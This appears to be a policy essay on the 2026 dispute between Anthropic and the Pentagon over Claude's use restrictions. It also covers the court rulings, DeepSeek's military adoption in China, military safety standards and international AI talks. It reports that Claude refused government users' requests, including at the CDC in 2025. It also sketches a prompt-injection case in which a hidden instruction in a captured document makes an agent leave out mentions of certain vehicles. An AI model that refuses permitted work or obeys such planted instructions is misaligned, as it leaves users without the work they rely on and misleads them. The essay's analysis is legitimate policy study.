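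Thayer (2026) makes the more persuasive argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces face operational uncertainty when the supplier of a vital tool keeps control over its lawful uses. Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. His worry is reasonable for refusals trained into a model, because a soldier may discover one only when the model declines an urgent request. But the two restrictions in dispute were contract terms and could not make Claude stop working. Dropping them would not have changed the model's trained behaviour. Lin noted that, on the government's own account, the risk it feared would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted its terms.

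### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. It considered the financial risk to one company less important than the military's access to AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

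The table draws on Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case No. 26-1049.

| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
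| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked, but she objected that the punishment was too broad and weakly justified. She thought the government was not acting as if it really feared sabotage, since it had kept negotiating with Anthropic and was discussing the use of Mythos, the company's newer model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

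Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They pointed out that Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The questions about the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly restricted models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority thought balancing such risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary.

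Lin had treated similar evidence as much weaker. The refusals the government kept citing in her court happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied. The appeals judges needed to find only that Hegseth had enough support for judging the risk unacceptable, not that Claude was likely to fail in a war.

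Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Clearinghouse's summary of the case. At the hearing on 19 May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. At the same hearing, Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies to every large language model, including those of the companies that might replace Anthropic.

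The definition matters because section 4713 covers anyone who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. If an openly declared safety restriction can count as manipulation, the law reaches many suppliers who wish the military no harm. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's words show it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also published *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which warns of more uncertainty for contractors.

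On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Writing on 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until a court changes one of the two rulings, other federal agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon may exclude it from its own systems and contracts.

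### What the restrictions achieved

Lin's account includes no case in which the two restrictions stopped a particular use of Claude. Amodei said the company had never objected to a specific military operation. Anthropic could not have seen the Pentagon break the rules, so the restrictions worked only as far as Pentagon officials chose to follow them, although officials who take contracts seriously may well have done so.

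The restrictions forced the Pentagon to ask openly for permission. Without them, Anthropic would have had nothing to refuse, and the public might have learned much less about the uses the Pentagon wanted to keep available. Lin's order also made public many of the emails and memos behind the decision. This public disclosure is a benefit of writing limits into a contract, even if the limits do not prevent the uses.

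The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes, and limited autonomous weapons in cases where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI also promised its own technical safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed "safety layer" "safety theater".

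One advantage of OpenAI's approach over Anthropic's is that a safeguard OpenAI runs itself can block a forbidden request, which a contract term cannot do. Whether the safeguard protects anyone depends on what OpenAI has set it to block. If only illegal uses are forbidden, it helps enforce the law but does not address Amodei's concern that surveillance law is out of date.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures taken against it over its refusal could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its $200 million agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Other developers considering a similar restriction will have noticed these consequences. The appeals court added to the pressure on them by treating a supplier's built-in safeguards as part of the evidence that the supplier is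 a risk.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. After announcing Mythos on 7 April, Anthropic discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. A developer with a clearly better product therefore keeps some influence even over a customer that has publicly blacklisted it.

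The dispute mostly supports the view that a strong adopter decides which safety practices it accepts. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic change its rules, rather than quietly changing them itself, as an army might by retraining a downloaded model. When the company refused, the Pentagon turned elsewhere. Anthropic's restrictions now keep the company out of the forbidden uses, but they do not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another model.

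### DeepSeek in the Chinese armed forces

China's armed forces can use DeepSeek's open-weight models without asking the company. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, reviewed procurement notices and found Chinese military and police bodies seeking systems built on these models. Such notices became more common during 2025. They are good evidence that units wanted the systems and perhaps had money for them, but not that suppliers delivered working products or that soldiers used them.

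Reuters had the same difficulty when it examined tenders, patents and research papers in October 2025. A November 2024 tender asked for robot dogs that could scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, but the unveiling does not show that the vehicle was issued to troops. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a laboratory result that does not show how Chinese commanders plan.

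The clearest signs of actual use come from less dramatic work. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that a Chinese military hospital had installed an R1 model to help doctors with treatment plans. A hospital can use such a model without reorganising its work, so adoption-capacity theory would predict this kind of use first, but it is weak evidence about the use of AI in weapons.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a larger body of evidence. Its 2026 work on what the Chinese military wants from AI draws on thousands of requests for proposals, which show interest in faster decisions, uncrewed vehicles and better target tracking. The main sample covers 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it can show what the Chinese military was already looking for but not how widely it later adopted DeepSeek.

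These documents are also a poor guide to safety. Both reviews mainly cover what Chinese units wanted AI to do, and neither establishes what safety tests the units carried out. A notice that didn't mention testing would be weak evidence of carelessness, since an army may keep its testing rules in separate or secret documents. Even an explicit testing requirement would not show that anyone had done the tests properly.

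China's armed forces do have reasons to test AI systems, whatever the developer's safety policy says, because commanders do not want a planning tool that invents enemy units. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), an earlier CSET study by Sam Bresnick, draws on dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence experts described technical problems that could hold back military AI. Chinese officials have also said publicly that humans will keep control of weapons.

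But an army that tests only whether a model does its job may miss how an enemy could manipulate it. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their inputs. A Chinese unit that downloaded the model would inherit this weakness. If the unit used an agent to summarise captured documents, an opponent could hide an instruction in one of them telling the agent to leave out any mention of certain vehicles.

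The Pentagon's position is therefore more like the Chinese military's than their suppliers' terms suggest. Both test and run models on their own systems, where the developer cannot observe them. But an American developer could refuse two uses in advance and make the customer look for another supplier, whereas DeepSeek gave up that option when it published R1 under a licence that did not restrict use.

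### Whether AI laboratories are the safer party

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute dispute the assumption made so far that AI companies are the careful side and armies the side that may drop precautions. They argue that the nuclear and defence industries spent decades developing strict ways to judge dangerous systems, based on limits to the risk that society would accept, and that AI companies have replaced these with vaguer methods while still using the word "safety". They call this "safety revisionism", and argue that fear of an arms race and of speculative threats to human existence has helped the companies lower the standard for military AI.

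The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, is an example of the older approach. Engineers start with a complete system, such as an aircraft with its crew and weapons, list the ways it could cause accidental harm, and rate each hazard by severity and probability. In the 2012 version, a "catastrophic" hazard is one that could kill someone or cause at least $10 million of damage. On the standard's example scale, a "remote" hazard has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand over the life of an item.

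A catastrophic hazard with a remote probability counts as a "serious" risk. If the probability rises to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the risk becomes "high". Engineers must try to remove the hazard by changing the design before they rely on warnings or training. An official must then accept any remaining risk, and greater risks require a more senior official.

Software gets a further check. A program that could fire a drone's weapon at the wrong person, with no chance for anyone to intervene, would fall into the most critical class. Engineers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of such a program and carry out thorough safety tests. A large language model can hardly meet that demand, because its code is fairly short and its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, which nobody can read as engineers read a program.

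Frontier safety frameworks focus on a model's dangerous abilities. They do not estimate how often the model will mistake a school bus for a missile launcher when it is connected to a particular drone's camera, so a model could pass every test in its developer's framework and still be unfit for identifying targets.

Lin's order gives some support to the claim that the newer methods are displacing the older ones. Before the Pentagon used a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud companies tested it with prompts that resembled real tasks and compared the answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic did not supervise these tests, which counts in the Pentagon's favour. But the tests resemble a laboratory's evaluation much more than a hazard analysis. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Pentagon may have analysed the hazards of the wider systems separately.

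A good reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that MIL-STD-882 deals with mishaps, which it defines as events that cause unintentional harm. If the Pentagon used Claude to monitor millions of Americans and the system worked perfectly, there would be no mishap to analyse. An army's engineering standards were never meant to restrain the army's choices, but use restrictions, refusals and customer monitoring deal with this kind of harm.

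A strict standard also protects people only if officials apply it, and in 2025 the Pentagon ordered deep cuts to its testing office. In the 2026 dispute, the laboratory said its model, Claude, was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that the contract not rule out that use. The Pentagon may not have used Claude recklessly, since its own rules on autonomous weapons still applied, but the dispute shows that a laboratory can argue for the more cautious position even when doing so seriously harms its own interests.

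Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that Anthropic had already sold Claude to the armed forces, where it helped analysts process more targets each day. In their view, a ban on fully autonomous weapons leaves out the more common danger that a tired officer approves a model's mistaken list of targets. This criticism is fair, because Anthropic's two restrictions covered extreme uses and left much ordinary military work to the customer's judgement.

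The appeals court's main worry was the one Katsas raised, that a model might stop unexpectedly and make an operation fail. An engineer following the system safety standard MIL-STD-882 would ask why the operation depended on an unpredictable model, and would want a backup. Replacing Claude with another company's model would leave that hazard largely unchanged. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore have the better argument about accidents, and AI companies could learn from their military customers. But the laboratories' practices also cover harms from deliberate misuse that military standards leave out.

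### International talks on military AI

If neither suppliers nor armies can be relied on to set sufficient limits, governments could agree on limits with each other. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn argued in February 2026 that armed forces were adopting AI faster than countries were learning to cooperate on its risks.

That month's international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, supported their argument. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its statement of principles, which called for risk assessments, thorough testing, training for the people who operate AI, and human responsibility for weapons. The United States and China both declined to sign. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a similar document. The principles were not binding, so neither country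 escaped any duty by refusing, but the two governments with the most advanced AI would not endorse even general promises to test it.

In 2023 the American government launched a separate political declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries joined, but China did not. The declaration asks them to test military AI rigorously and ensure people can detect and stop unintended behaviour. A country can adopt these practices without revealing how its weapons work, much as Soviet engineers could learn from an American speech that coded locks were worth building. But nobody checks whether the countries that joined follow them.

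The United States and China have made one narrow agreement on military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country had an obvious interest in the other's restraint. They have less reason to press each other about targeting systems, because a flawed one used in a regional war would mostly kill people from other countries.
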